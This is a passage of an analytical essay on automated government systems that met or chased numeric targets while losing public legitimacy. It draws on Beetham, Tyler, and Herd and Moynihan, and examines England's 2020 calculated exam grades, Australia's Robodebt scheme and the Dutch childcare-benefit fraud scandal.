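# Automated government systems that meet their targets and lose public legitimacy

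## Legitimacy, procedural justice and administrative burden

Governments use automated systems to look for benefit fraud, answer telephones, calculate debts, set grades and remove online posts. Officials usually judge these systems by a number, such as money saved, cases closed or average waiting time. In several well-known episodes, including the pursuit of welfare debts in Australia and of supposed childcare-benefit fraud in the Netherlands, officials could point to good figures while the people affected came to see the authority behind the system as unfair or impossible to challenge. Explaining how both can happen takes political theory, psychology and public administration at least as much as computing.

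In 2020, the British government cancelled England's summer school exams because of the pandemic and directed Ofqual, the exams regulator, to arrange calculated grades instead. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, said the aim was to maintain standards and keep grades broadly in line with earlier years (*Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, 2020). Ofqual used a statistical model that drew on teachers' rankings of their own pupils and lowered many of the grades those teachers had proposed. Four days after the release of A-level results, which decide university places, Ofqual let students have the teacher's grade wherever it was higher. That September, Taylor told MPs that the approach had failed to win public confidence even while "operating exactly as we had intended it to" (*Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, 2020).

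This section examines the general claim that an automated system can meet the target its owners set while the authority behind it loses legitimacy, which the target doesn't measure. The claim has several parts, and any of them can be false in a given case. The system may also have missed its target, so that bad performance explains the anger. People may have hated the policy itself and would have hated it just as much if human clerks had administered it. Or a minister or journalist may have announced a collapse of legitimacy that nobody measured.

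### Legitimacy as belief and as justification

An authority has perceived legitimacy when the people subject to it believe that it has the right to decide and is using that right properly. It has normative legitimacy when its power is actually justified, whatever people believe. An authority can have either kind without the other. A fraud model that wrongly flags only members of a small, disliked minority might be popular with everyone else, but its popularity would not justify it. People may distrust a court that follows scrupulously fair rules if decades of bad courts in their town have taught them to expect the worst.

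Social scientists mostly study legitimacy as a belief, an approach they take from the German sociologist Max Weber. As Beetham (1991) reports in *The Legitimation of Power*, Weber held that power is legitimate where the people involved in it, both dominant and subordinate, believe it to be so. Weber traced that belief to rational-legal rules, tradition and a leader's charisma. Beetham, a political theorist, calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, the powerful can manufacture it, and a government that loses it has merely failed at public relations. By that logic, Beetham says, the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because their publicity was poor.

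In Beetham's alternative account, power is legitimate when people's beliefs would justify it, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. The researcher judges how well a system of power fits the values of the society that lives under it. Beetham does not ask, as a philosopher would, whether those values are themselves defensible.

The comparison has three levels: power has to conform to established rules, beliefs shared by rulers and ruled have to justify those rules, and the ruled have to have shown consent through actions such as voting or entering into a contract. Each level can fail on its own, and GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*, a short guide to the literature, names each failure. A breach of the rules is illegitimacy, a gap between rules and beliefs is a legitimacy deficit, and a withdrawal of consent is de-legitimation. An agency whose software raises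 debts with no basis in law is an example of illegitimacy. An agency that lawfully makes claimants prove their innocence, in a country where people believe accusers should have to prove guilt, has a legitimacy deficit. Refusals to take part, by claimants or by the staff and schools that supply the data, would be de-legitimation.

Beetham also says the shared beliefs must cover where rightful authority comes from, what qualities a holder of power should have, and whether the arrangement serves a general interest. Automation probably strains the beliefs about qualities most. Few people dispute that a tax authority may check benefit claims, but many more might object to it stopping a family's income on the basis of a data match.

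A defender of Weber can say that beliefs have reasons, and that a careful Weberian would study them. Beetham has some sympathy with this. But the dispute matters in practice during a backlash, because officials who think of legitimacy as opinion will try to communicate better. Taylor doubted that better communication would have saved the exam grades, or that a better algorithm would have made them much more acceptable, and attributed the trouble to the nature of the process. That is close to Beetham's view, since candidates believed that people earn grades by sitting exams, and no presentation of the model could make it fit that belief.

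Legitimacy also depends on who is judging, and agencies answer to more than one audience. *Legitimacy practices, algorithms, and the new bureaucratic quantification* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) examines more than fifty years of reports by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress. It argues that the adoption of algorithms has changed what makes an agency's authority legitimate in the eyes of the state. If that is right, good figures do give an agency some legitimacy with auditors and ministers. But the term "perceived legitimacy" refers to the beliefs of the people whose cases make up the figures.

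### Trust, satisfaction and legality

Trust in government is the expectation that public bodies will act competently and in good faith. Bradford, Jackson and Hough (2016), in *Trust in justice*, distinguish trust in police and courts from legitimacy, which is the belief that an institution has a right to its power and that one ought to obey it. Someone may not bother to report a burglary because she expects the police to do nothing, yet still believe that an officer is entitled to stop and question her. She may also trust her bank's fraud software completely but deny that the bank has any right to fine her.

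Trust and legitimacy are less separate than the example suggests. Jackson and Gau (2015) note in *Carving up concepts* that the most influential definition of legitimacy includes trust in the institution. They argue that the two overlap if people judge an institution by how its officers use their power. The definition above has the same overlap because it mentions using the right to decide "properly". A fall in measured trust is therefore some evidence, though indirect, of a fall in legitimacy.

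States also trust or distrust their citizens. *Citizen–State Relationship in the Era of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, from the DIG1t0 research group, proposes studying trust in this direction, including how policymakers' distrust of citizens feeds their interest in automating decisions. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper says that very little is known about this. It does draw attention to a choice built into every enforcement system, whether to stop payments before making enquiries.

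Satisfaction with a result or service is different from accepting an institution's legitimacy. After an election in a stable democracy, supporters of the losing party are dissatisfied, but most still accept that the winners may govern. Conversely, a pupil may be delighted that a formula gave her a better grade than she expected and still think the formula absurd. Political scientists, following David Easton, call approval of particular outputs "specific support" and attachment to the institution "diffuse support". Legitimacy matters mainly for getting losers to accept a result, since winners would have gone along anyway, so an average satisfaction score is a poor measure of it.

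Beetham uses the British electoral system to show that legitimacy can weaken without anyone breaking the law. The candidate with the most votes in each constituency wins the seat, and this rule had increasingly given parties shares of seats far from their shares of votes. In Beetham's account, people had always thought that elections should represent voters, and the results drifted away from that belief. Beetham adds that legitimacy weakened before the public acknowledged it. This is plausible, and an automated system could lose its justification in the same way for years before a scandal. It also makes the claim risky to test, because a loss of legitimacy that nobody has yet expressed is very easy to assert.

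### Why people accept decisions that go against them

Procedural justice is the perceived fairness of how an authority makes a decision and treats the person concerned, as distinct from whether the outcome is favourable. The American psychologist Tom Tyler built a theory of legitimacy on it. His early study *What Is Procedural Justice* drew on interviews with 652 people who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Their view of the procedure strongly influenced their satisfaction with the outcome and their rating of the authority.

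In Tyler's account, people look for four things. Voice is the chance to tell one's side before the authority decides. It helps even people who lose, provided they think someone sincerely considered what they said. Neutrality means applying the same rules to everyone and showing how the rules led to the decision. Respect means courtesy and regard for people's rights, including practical help such as telling them where to go and what to do next. People infer from the other three whether the decision maker has trustworthy motives, meaning that the official was honest, listened and was trying to do right by them.

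Software can apply one rule to a million cases more consistently than clerks can, but it is harder for an automated system to give people a voice. Such a system usually decides from records that the agency already holds, and the person concerned learns of the decision when it takes effect. Taylor's first lesson from the exam grades was that no grading process will keep public confidence unless it lets individuals affect their fate by showing what they can do. This is a complaint about voice, although Taylor does not use the word.

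People cannot judge a program's motives, because it has none. Bradford and colleagues similarly argue that it makes little sense to trust the law itself, which they compare to a heavy rock that can crush a person only if somebody moves it. People do attribute intentions to institutions, though. A parent who receives a computer-generated demand will presumably judge the agency that sent it by small signs, such as whether the letter is written as if the parent were guilty and whether anyone answers the telephone. These signs may matter more than the quality of the decision rule. *How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* found that views of whether judges were trustworthy and cared about the public had more influence on the courts' legitimacy than views of how fairly they made decisions. If that holds for benefit offices, making an algorithm more accurate and explaining it better would leave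 much of the problem unsolved.

According to the theory, a person who loses a case often cannot tell whether the decision was correct, but she can tell how the authority treated her. Police, judges and other officials represent a group that most people care about belonging to, such as the nation or the community, and she takes fair treatment as a sign that she counts as a member. She then finds it easier to believe that the authority acts appropriately, to accept that it has a right to its power, and so to feel a duty to obey it. People who feel that duty comply even when nobody is watching, which researchers call voluntary compliance. An authority that has lost voluntary compliance has to pay for surveillance and penalties instead.

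Bradford and colleagues report that contacts with police that people find unfair greatly damage trust, while fair contacts raise it much less. One explanation is that people in countries like Britain and the United States expect fairness, so they notice only unfairness. If the same asymmetry holds for automated decisions, a system that treats nineteen people properly and the twentieth badly could lower trust overall even though its average performance looks excellent.

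Most of this evidence comes from surveys about police and courts, which leave cause and effect uncertain. Somebody who already respects the courts may remember her hearing as fairer than it was. Experiments with automated decisions test the theory more directly. *Legitimacy, trust and legal cynicism* (Jackson and Oliveira, 2021) explicitly speculates that messages of oppression, marginalisation and neglect over a lifetime can also undermine legitimacy. Neglect may be the relevant one for a claimant whose calls go unanswered, since no official has spoken to her, rudely or otherwise.

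### Administrative burden

Much contact with the state is impersonal in this way, consisting of forms, waiting and hunting for documents. The American policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan call the resulting difficulties administrative burden, and their 2018 book of that name divides them into learning, compliance and psychological costs. For a parent claiming child benefit, a regular payment that most British families can receive, the learning costs are the effort of finding out that the benefit exists, whether she qualifies and which changes in her life she must report. The compliance costs are the form, the documents and the time on the telephone. The psychological costs are the stress of depending on an uncertain decision and of feeling under suspicion. Herd and Moynihan argue that policymakers often choose these burdens deliberately or at least tolerate them. They also argue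 that the burdens fall hardest on people with the least time, money and health, and keep some eligible people from claiming at all, which researchers call non-take-up.

Somebody has to establish the facts of a claim, so reducing the burden on citizens often increases the burden on the agency, and vice versa. Automation can shift it in either direction. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) records both shifts within one programme. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays child benefit, matched claims against flight records to find parents who might have moved abroad. In a pilot, staff first checked HMRC's own payroll data for signs that a flagged parent still had a job in Britain. This check removed 12% of the matches, and those parents kept their payments without having to answer any questions.

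When HMRC expanded the programme in August 2025, it dropped that first check because it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff it was using. Parents then had to answer for themselves whether they still lived in Britain, after HMRC had stopped their money. Those who had travelled to the European Economic Area got a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. Later that autumn, HMRC brought back a simpler payroll check and restored some payments automatically, which moved part of the work back to the agency.

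In its initial assessment, HMRC expected eligible parents to face a small burden, and considered this better than asking every claimant to reconfirm eligibility periodically. Ten minutes from each of the 6.9 million families on child benefit would come to more than a million hours. Even ten hours from each of the 23,794 claimants in the first round of enquiries would come to less than a quarter of that. But these totals don't show how the burden is distributed, and a ten-minute form does not interrupt anyone's income. The hours parents spend are also missing from an agency's accounts, so handing a check over to the public looks like a saving in staff time.

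### Objectives, proxies and three questions

In engineering, an objective is the quantity that designers build a system to maximise or minimise. A public body's purpose can seldom be expressed as a single quantity. In evidence to the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020), Taylor listed Ofqual's statutory duties: grades must be valid, maintain standards from year to year and command public confidence. Year-to-year standards are easy to express as a distribution of grades, which a model can reproduce, but public confidence can't be expressed this way. The distribution therefore served as a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want and leaves part of it out. In this case it left out public confidence, even though Ofqual's founding law required it.

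The stated metric is the number by which a system's owners judge it, and it is often the same as the proxy. Suppose one version of a fraud check stops £10 million of wrong payments and suspends 4,000 families who are entitled to their money, while another stops £9.7 million and suspends 400. An official who compares savings will choose the first, even if she is not callous, because the comparison leaves out the families. Her choice is locally optimal, meaning best by the stated metric within one programme, ignoring effects outside that metric. Some of those families may later ignore letters from the health service or stop claiming help with rent. This spillover affects other departments' budgets, but the fraud programme still reports its £10 million. Economists and computer scientists have formal models of what follows when a target omits something of value. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*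 (Abiri, 2026) distinguishes whether an AI system pursues the right objectives from who had the right to set them.

Three questions turn the general claim into something that a particular case can support or contradict:

1. What did the system's owners measure, and did the system actually do well by that measure?
2. What did they leave out?
3. What evidence is there that legitimacy fell?

Every metric leaves out nearly everything. An omission helps to explain a loss of legitimacy only if the people affected minded what was left out, and if measuring it would plausibly have led the system's owners to act differently. A missing count of wrongly suspended families might meet both conditions.

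Evidence of a fall in legitimacy varies in strength. The most direct would be a survey, before and after, of people subject to the system and similar people it never affected, about the agency's right to decide. Agencies rarely commission one. Beetham holds that researchers should look instead to law, shared values and acts of consent, which are open to public inspection, and not to "the private recesses of people's minds". On this view, court rulings and organised refusals count as evidence, and they are often the only evidence available. However, a ruling establishes that an agency broke the law, not what the public thought of it. Press coverage is weaker still, because it reflects a few striking cases and editors' interests. For the exam grades, Taylor's two statements provide evidence that the regulator admitted losing public confidence and that the policy was reversed within days. Both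 are significant, since regulators are reluctant to make such admissions, but neither shows how far the damage extended beyond that summer's grades to Ofqual's right to set grades at all.

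## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme in which the Australian government used annual tax records to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of current and former welfare recipients. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 under several official names. The scheme led to many legal rulings, refunds and official admissions, but there is little survey evidence of how it affected recipients' view of the government.

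The fullest account comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the commission's final report, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has released an official summary of the other chapters. The Department of Human Services paid benefits under the name Centrelink and ran the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and law.

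### How averaging created debts

Australian law based each welfare payment on what the recipient earned in that fortnight, but employers reported pay to the tax office as an annual total. Human Services had compared these totals with recipients' declarations for years, and treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records.

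Under Robodebt, Human Services made the same comparison but acted on it differently:

1. Software compared the employer's figure with the income that the recipient had declared.
2. Where the two differed, Human Services wrote to the recipient and told her to explain the difference online.
3. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights of the period the employer had given, often the whole year.
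4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received that fortnight, the software recorded an overpayment. Human Services then demanded the total, and could add a 10% penalty.

Human Services collected these debts by cutting current benefits, taking tax refunds or sending in private debt collectors.

In a simplified example with invented rates, a recipient can earn $150 a fortnight before her benefit falls, and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar she earns above that. A woman earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the financial year and then loses her job. For the other 13 she claims a benefit of $500 a fortnight and truthfully reports no income. She is entitled to the full $6,500 she receives.

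Her employer reports that she earned $20,800 that year. Spread over 26 fortnights, this comes to $800 a fortnight, including the fortnights when she had no job:

- Overpayment per fortnight: 0.5 × ($800 − $150) = $325
- Debt: 13 × $325 = $4,225
- Debt with the 10% penalty: $4,647.50

Averaging creates a debt, even though it doesn't change her annual income, because a benefit can't fall below zero. At these rates, her benefit reaches zero when she earns $1,150 a fortnight, so the last $450 of her pay in each working fortnight had no effect on it. Averaging moves half of her pay into the fortnights when she was unemployed, where most of it counts against her benefit. If her employer had given the exact dates of the job, the software would have put her pay in the right fortnights and found no debt, but employers only had to specify the financial year.

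Averaging gives the right answer for someone with the same pay every fortnight, but many people on benefits have irregular work. Human Services had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. In a 2014 analysis, it found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff had calculated by hand. That figure doesn't measure the size of the errors, since it would include differences of a few dollars, but it should have prompted further investigation.

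### Savings targets and output per official

In its 2015–16 budget, the government expected a package of welfare measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Cabinet approved a plan for 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, with expected gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 a review. The government later added more years. The scheme's budgeted savings eventually reached $4.772 billion, according to the commission.

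The targets put pressure on the people who ran the scheme. Human Services' compliance branch was already under pressure in 2014 to carry out more reviews. Karen Harfield, who managed compliance from 2016, told the commission that senior staff resisted an overhaul because budget targets required more interventions (The New Daily, *Top staff resistant to robodebt overhaul*, 2022). Human Services also paid its debt collectors a commission on what they recovered.

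Reversing the burden of proof made such numbers look possible. When Human Services launched the full online system in September 2016, it went from about 20,000 reviews a year to 20,000 letters a week, roughly fifty times the pace, although a letter is not a finished review. Most of the work in an old review was finding out what somebody had earned and when. Now the recipient had to do that work, and if she didn't, the software finished the case without it. If an officer needed four hours for a proper review, 20,000 reviews would take 80,000 hours, while 20,000 unanswered letters would take almost no staff time and would still produce debts.

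In pilots in 2015, about 60% of recipients did not respond, far above the rate assumed in the budget. Many had moved house or no longer checked their Centrelink messages. By late January 2017, Human Services had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Those who did respond had to do administrative work that officials had once done. They needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the Human Services website had told people to keep them for six months. Staff had also left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

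Human Services reported that about 80% of the letters it sent between July and December 2016 had ended in a debt. Because a debt was the default outcome, that figure included people who never saw the letter. Treating it as a high success rate, or as a 20% error rate as critics did, assumes that all of those debts were real. In 2017, Human Services added a manual step before averaging, and about 48% of people who received a letter under the revised process ended up with no debt. The manual step may not explain the whole change, because Human Services may also have been writing to different people by then.

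The gain in output didn't last either. The online system worked so badly that Human Services had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries. Over its life, the scheme saved an estimated $406 million, less than a tenth of the budgeted amount, and cost $971 million to run, suspend and wind back. The commission put the net loss at $565 million. Robodebt therefore failed by its own stated measure, and seemed to succeed only while ministers could judge it by the number of letters sent and debts raised.

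### What officials did with the warnings

In late 2014, Social Services' lawyers advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be lawful. In February 2015, Human Services told Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, that Social Services thought new legislation would be needed. By early March, officials had written a version of the proposal for Cabinet that left out averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. The commission concluded that one senior official had set out to mislead Cabinet, and that Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services, had known the document was misleading and stayed silent.

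Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors in early 2016 that the process missed information needed to calculate a debt properly. That December, the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, wrote to the minister for human services, Alan Tudge, about inaccurate debts, unjustified penalties and debt collection that began without warning. Tudge made the system easier to use, but he kept income averaging and the reversed burden of proof. He also used recipients' information in the media to discourage criticism, which the commission called an abuse of power.

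The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about the government, investigated the scheme in early 2017. Social Services at first withheld its 2014 legal advice. It later provided that advice along with new advice that contradicted it, and incorrectly said that Human Services had changed the process since 2014. The Ombudsman's April report criticised technical faults but not the scheme's legality, and ministers kept citing it as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

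Recipients could also appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017, one of its members, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaged tax data could not prove a debt. Human Services did not appeal, and one of its managers later accepted that this was an admission that the ruling was correct. It followed tribunal orders in individual cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. Since the tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. The scheme thus offered some contestability (a practical chance to challenge a decision and have it changed), but only to people who could work out what had happened to them, and their appeals could not change the averaging rule.

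In August 2018, a private law firm sent Social Services draft advice that averaging was not permitted. The department paid the bill but never had the advice finalised.

### The end of the scheme and its costs

Two recipients forced the government to address the legality of averaging by suing in the Federal Court in 2019. Human Services recalculated the first woman's debt as zero, hoping to end her case before the court could rule on averaging. In September, the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government then settled the case of the second woman, Deanna Amato, and the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on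 averaged income alone.

In 2020, the government agreed to refund $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancel $1.751 billion in debts. Sources differ on how many people were affected. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that about 433,000 people had illegitimate debts raised against them, while the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

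A first class action led to payments of about $112 million in 2022, and the claimants' lawyers later appealed for more. The Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland had said in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* that the agreement could be the largest class action settlement in Australian history. AAP News reports in *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* that about 125,000 people are due compensation, so the average will be around $3,800. Payments to people who chose an individual assessment will not begin until mid-2028.

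SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, which is roughly the sum of the cancelled debts, the two rounds of compensation and the associated costs. If the total was calculated that way, most of it is money the government never had a right to claim, so it shouldn't be added to the commission's figure for the net loss.

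The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after becoming caught up in the scheme. It knew of another death that appeared to have resulted from a letter in 2017, and was confident there had been others. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, could not say how many, and the commission accepted that a reliable count would be hard to gather. By July 2017, Tudge knew that at least two people had died and that their families saw the scheme as a factor. The commission found that he still did not order a comprehensive review.

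### Evidence of lost trust

In *The other cost of Robodebt*, the media scholar Terry Flew quotes the commission's finding that Robodebt "undermined trust in government and confidence in the social security system". The finding appears in the commission's chapter on advocacy groups and legal services, and another chapter lists loss of faith in government among the effects on individuals. The commission heard 115 witnesses and received 1,099 submissions. These accounts are good evidence that some people lost trust and why, but people the scheme had hurt were more likely to come forward. Flew also says that Robodebt damaged trust in AI, automation and the media, but he gives no survey figures.

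No survey series seems to have asked welfare recipients about the government's right to decide their cases both before 2015 and after 2019. National polls on trust would be a poor substitute, because recipients are a minority of voters and the pandemic began a few months after averaging ended. Election results are also weak evidence, because voters had many other concerns. The governing coalition won in May 2019 while the scheme was still running, and lost in 2022 to a Labor Party that had promised a royal commission. The damage may have been severe among recipients but slight among everyone else. Even among recipients it had limits, since those who went to the tribunal or the courts were relying on other institutions of the same state.

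There is less evidence that Robodebt reduced trust in later programmes. The commission noted that Services Australia planned to take debt collection back from private firms, and said it would be understandable if people found it hard to trust the agency with this work. That expectation is reasonable, but it is not a measurement of trust. Opposition in the 2026 dispute over disability support budgets would be evidence of lost trust from Robodebt only if it were stronger than it would have been otherwise, because people who depend on such a budget have other good reasons to worry about how the government calculates it.

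The commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them for fairness and usability. Services Australia says the government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

### Illegality, concealment and the missing measure

Robodebt was unlawful and officials hid this, so perhaps it needed more honest officials rather than a better metric. Human Services measured the errors in averaging in 2014 and went ahead anyway. A manager stopped a draft brief on the 2015 pilot from going to Kathryn Campbell. The commission found that Campbell herself decided that the consultancy PwC should not deliver a nearly finished critical report. A separate account, AAP's *Kathryn Campbell*, adds that she failed to seek legal advice or respond to whistleblowers. Officials who did this would probably also have hidden a count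 of wrongly charged recipients.

But the savings target helps to explain the concealment. According to the official summary, the commission concluded that Campbell kept quiet about the Cabinet document knowing that Morrison wanted the scheme and that the promised savings depended on averaging. It also found that the focus on savings and numbers meant stopping the scheme was never an option. A second number, such as the share of debts that fell to zero once somebody found the payslips, would have changed little if only the same executives had seen it. If the Ombudsman and Parliament had seen it every month, the claim that the debts were accurate would have been much harder to maintain. Several of the commission's recommendations would similarly share information beyond the people it might embarrass, for example by publishing significant tribunal decisions or giving the finance department the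 assumptions behind savings estimates.

The scheme's illegality also can't explain all of the anger. If Parliament had legalised averaging in 2015, the woman in the example would still have faced a demand for $4,225 after reporting her income honestly, with no prospect of a refund. The Australian Council of Social Service complained about wrong sums, missing records and the lack of help from staff almost three years before the court's declaration. The commission treated the scheme's unfairness and unlawfulness as separate faults.

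Robodebt is an awkward example of a system that met its target and lost legitimacy, because it missed its target by more than 90%. Officials realised while the scheme was running that it would never deliver the promised savings. An honest forecast of the net savings should have been enough to stop it, even if nobody had measured legitimacy.

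## Fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits

Dutch parents who use formal childcare can claim an allowance towards its cost, and those on low incomes get the most. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) reports that the tax authority, which runs the allowance, wrongly labelled an estimated 26,000 recipients as deliberate fraudsters between 2012 and 2018. Software played a smaller part than in Robodebt. It picked out some claims for staff to check, but officials and judges turned small errors into large debts, and staff stopped payments to whole groups of parents on suspicion of fraud by someone else.

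### How small errors became large debts

The tax authority's benefits department paid the allowance in advance, based on the parent's own estimates, and checked it afterwards. Until 2011, its computer systems were so inadequate that a check could come five years after the award. Even parents who followed every rule could end up owing money. One official told the parliamentary inquiry that produced *Unprecedented injustice* (House of Representatives, 2020) that misjudging childcare by half an hour a day could add up to €1,200 over a year.

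Each parent had to pay a share of the childcare bill. If she couldn't show that she had paid her full share, the department set her allowance at zero and reclaimed everything, an approach officials called "all or nothing". The amount reclaimed could be up to 25 times her own share.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a parent's childcare costs €10,400 a year and the allowance covers €10,000. She owes the remaining €400 but pays only €300. The department would demand the full €10,000 from her, not the missing €100. If it also thought she had acted with malice or gross negligence, it would refuse her a personal repayment plan. She would then have to pay about €417 a month for two years, and could lose her car or home if she failed to pay.

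In 2004, the advisory arm of the Council of State recommended a hardship clause, which would have let the department make exceptions to the rules in extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because it wanted the department to apply the rules mechanically, and parliament passed the law without the clause.

The courts then made the law harsher. In late 2012, Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, still assumed that the department could limit its repayment demands to the parents' own shares. That December, the Council of State's judicial arm, the highest court for these cases, ruled that a parent who couldn't prove full payment was entitled to no benefit. Weekers then agreed to recover the full amount. Parents at De Appelbloesem, a childminding agency whose owner had committed fraud, wrote to ministers about demands of €8,000 to more than €30,000. The court ended this "all or nothing"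 rule in October 2019. The 2020 inquiry concluded that judges had for years helped to apply the law more ruthlessly than its text required.

### What the risk model did

The department began using a risk classification model in 2013. The fullest description comes from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. Staff trained the model on past claims known to be correct or incorrect, which produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare provider. Every month, the model added up the points for each new or changed claim and produced a risk score between 0 and 1. The 100 claims with the highest scores went to staff, who checked them manually but couldn't see what had raised the scores.

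A high score delayed the payment, and an official usually asked the parent for documents. The score did not itself end an allowance or create a debt. But the official applied the same strict rules as other officials, so incomplete paperwork could still lead to a refusal or a demand to repay money already received.

One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In written answers to MPs, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2021), the finance ministry gave two reasons for including it, neither of which concerned childcare. One was the "Bulgarian fraud", in which a gang used false addresses to collect housing and healthcare benefits. The other was the risk of mistakes in foreign students' claims for rent benefit. The department removed the indicator in 2018 because it no longer helped to predict errors.

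Nationality has some legal relevance, because foreigners are entitled to the allowance only if they are in the country lawfully. However, the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it also rated foreigners who were entitled to the allowance as riskier. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Bouwmeester writes that the algorithm disproportionately targeted minorities with a second nationality, but the regulator found that the model counted anyone with Dutch nationality as Dutch. The department also unlawfully kept records of second nationalities, which may explain the confusion.

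At 100 claims a month, the model would have selected about 7,000 claims between 2013 and 2018, some of which must have passed the check or contained real errors. The department said that in principle it checked every claim scoring above 0.8, so the total may have been higher. But the model's selections alone probably don't account for 26,000 wrongly labelled parents.

The way the tax authority recorded suspicions did further damage. Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, in *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, studied it using system safety, an engineering approach that looks for the causes of accidents in how the parts of a system interact. They identified three failures:

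- **Conflicting records.** Several divisions entered fraud signals in one central database but followed different standards. Caseworkers couldn't tell who had added or changed a signal.
- **A feedback loop.** The tax authority kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence. Risk models sent any new signal about them to a caseworker, and until 2019 staff also used data from the list to train and test those models. Being under suspicion therefore made a finding of fraud more likely, whether or not it was correct. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.
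- **A misunderstood box.** Officials ticked a box marked "1x1" when a case needed further assessment. Debt collectors thought it meant proven fraud and that the person had no right to a personal payment plan.

A more accurate model would not have corrected the debt collectors' mistake. Enbergs and colleagues don't estimate how many parents each failure harmed, so they explain how harm could spread but don't show which failure mattered most.

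### Stopping payments to whole groups

In August 2013, the tax authority set up a team called CAF to investigate "facilitators", people who organised fraud by others. These included childminding agencies. On the team's advice, the benefits department would set a date for stopping the allowance of every parent who used a suspect agency. Parents then had to prove their entitlement with many documents.

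In February 2014, the tax authority's managing director, Hans Blokpoel, said that 80% of the people in these cases were "bad" and 20% "good". He later testified that the figures were assumptions, meant as a warning about harm to innocent people. His superior accepted the method anyway. Also that February, managers lowered the threshold for stopping a benefit from serious doubt to reasonable doubt.

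Even if the 80/20 split had been right, stopping payments to 300 families would have harmed 60 innocent ones. In the CAF 11 case, officials decided to stop the allowances of about 302 parents more than a month before anyone inspected the agency's records. After the inspection, investigators and prosecutors agreed there was no evidence of fraud at the agency.

Staff also used nationality in this work. In response to a tip about 120 to 150 people, they pulled the records of every Ghanaian citizen who had applied since the start of 2013, but they took no further action.

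The same organisation was much more lenient about mistakes in tax returns. Blokpoel testified that officials on the tax side first asked whether an error was deliberate and usually just corrected it. This suggests that the benefits rules and the way staff enforced them did more harm than the model. If the department had switched off the model but kept the group stops and "all or nothing", the CAF 11 parents would have been no better off. With proportionate corrections and ordinary repayment plans, a high risk score would usually have meant a delay and perhaps a modest bill.

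### Earning back €25 million a year

In 2013, the finance ministry drew up what it called a business case for fighting benefit fraud. The benefits department received €25 million a year for extra checks, including funding for about 100 new posts from April 2014. It had to recoup that sum every year by reducing incorrect awards.

The department's director, Gerard Blankestijn, told the 2020 inquiry that the proceeds came from regular work, such as rejecting claims from people who didn't live in the Netherlands. If so, much of the money was saved legitimately. But money withheld from a parent with a missing receipt counted toward the target just as much as money withheld from a criminal. While "all or nothing" applied, a €100 mistake could add €10,000 to the department's proceeds. This gave the department an incentive to investigate groups with poor paperwork.

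A project at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, had a similar logic. It aimed to force bad childminding agencies out of business, partly by stopping payments to parents whose records contained errors. Officials knew beforehand that most agencies had faulty contracts or timesheets.

The best evidence of the target's influence is that in late 2018, managers moved staff from handling objections to carrying out checks so that the department could complete the business case. As a result, the department put off 1,950 objections by six weeks. The savings target thus directly reduced people's ability to contest decisions. Managers also seem to have still been trying hard to reach the target in its fifth year, although the staffing change doesn't prove that they reached it every year.

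Weekers said that the business case would have been fine if nobody had treated it as a target. But a second inquiry concluded in *Blind voor mens en recht* (House of Representatives, 2024) that such business cases gave agencies "an incentive to look for more fraud, even where none existed".

### Why the courts and ministers didn't stop it

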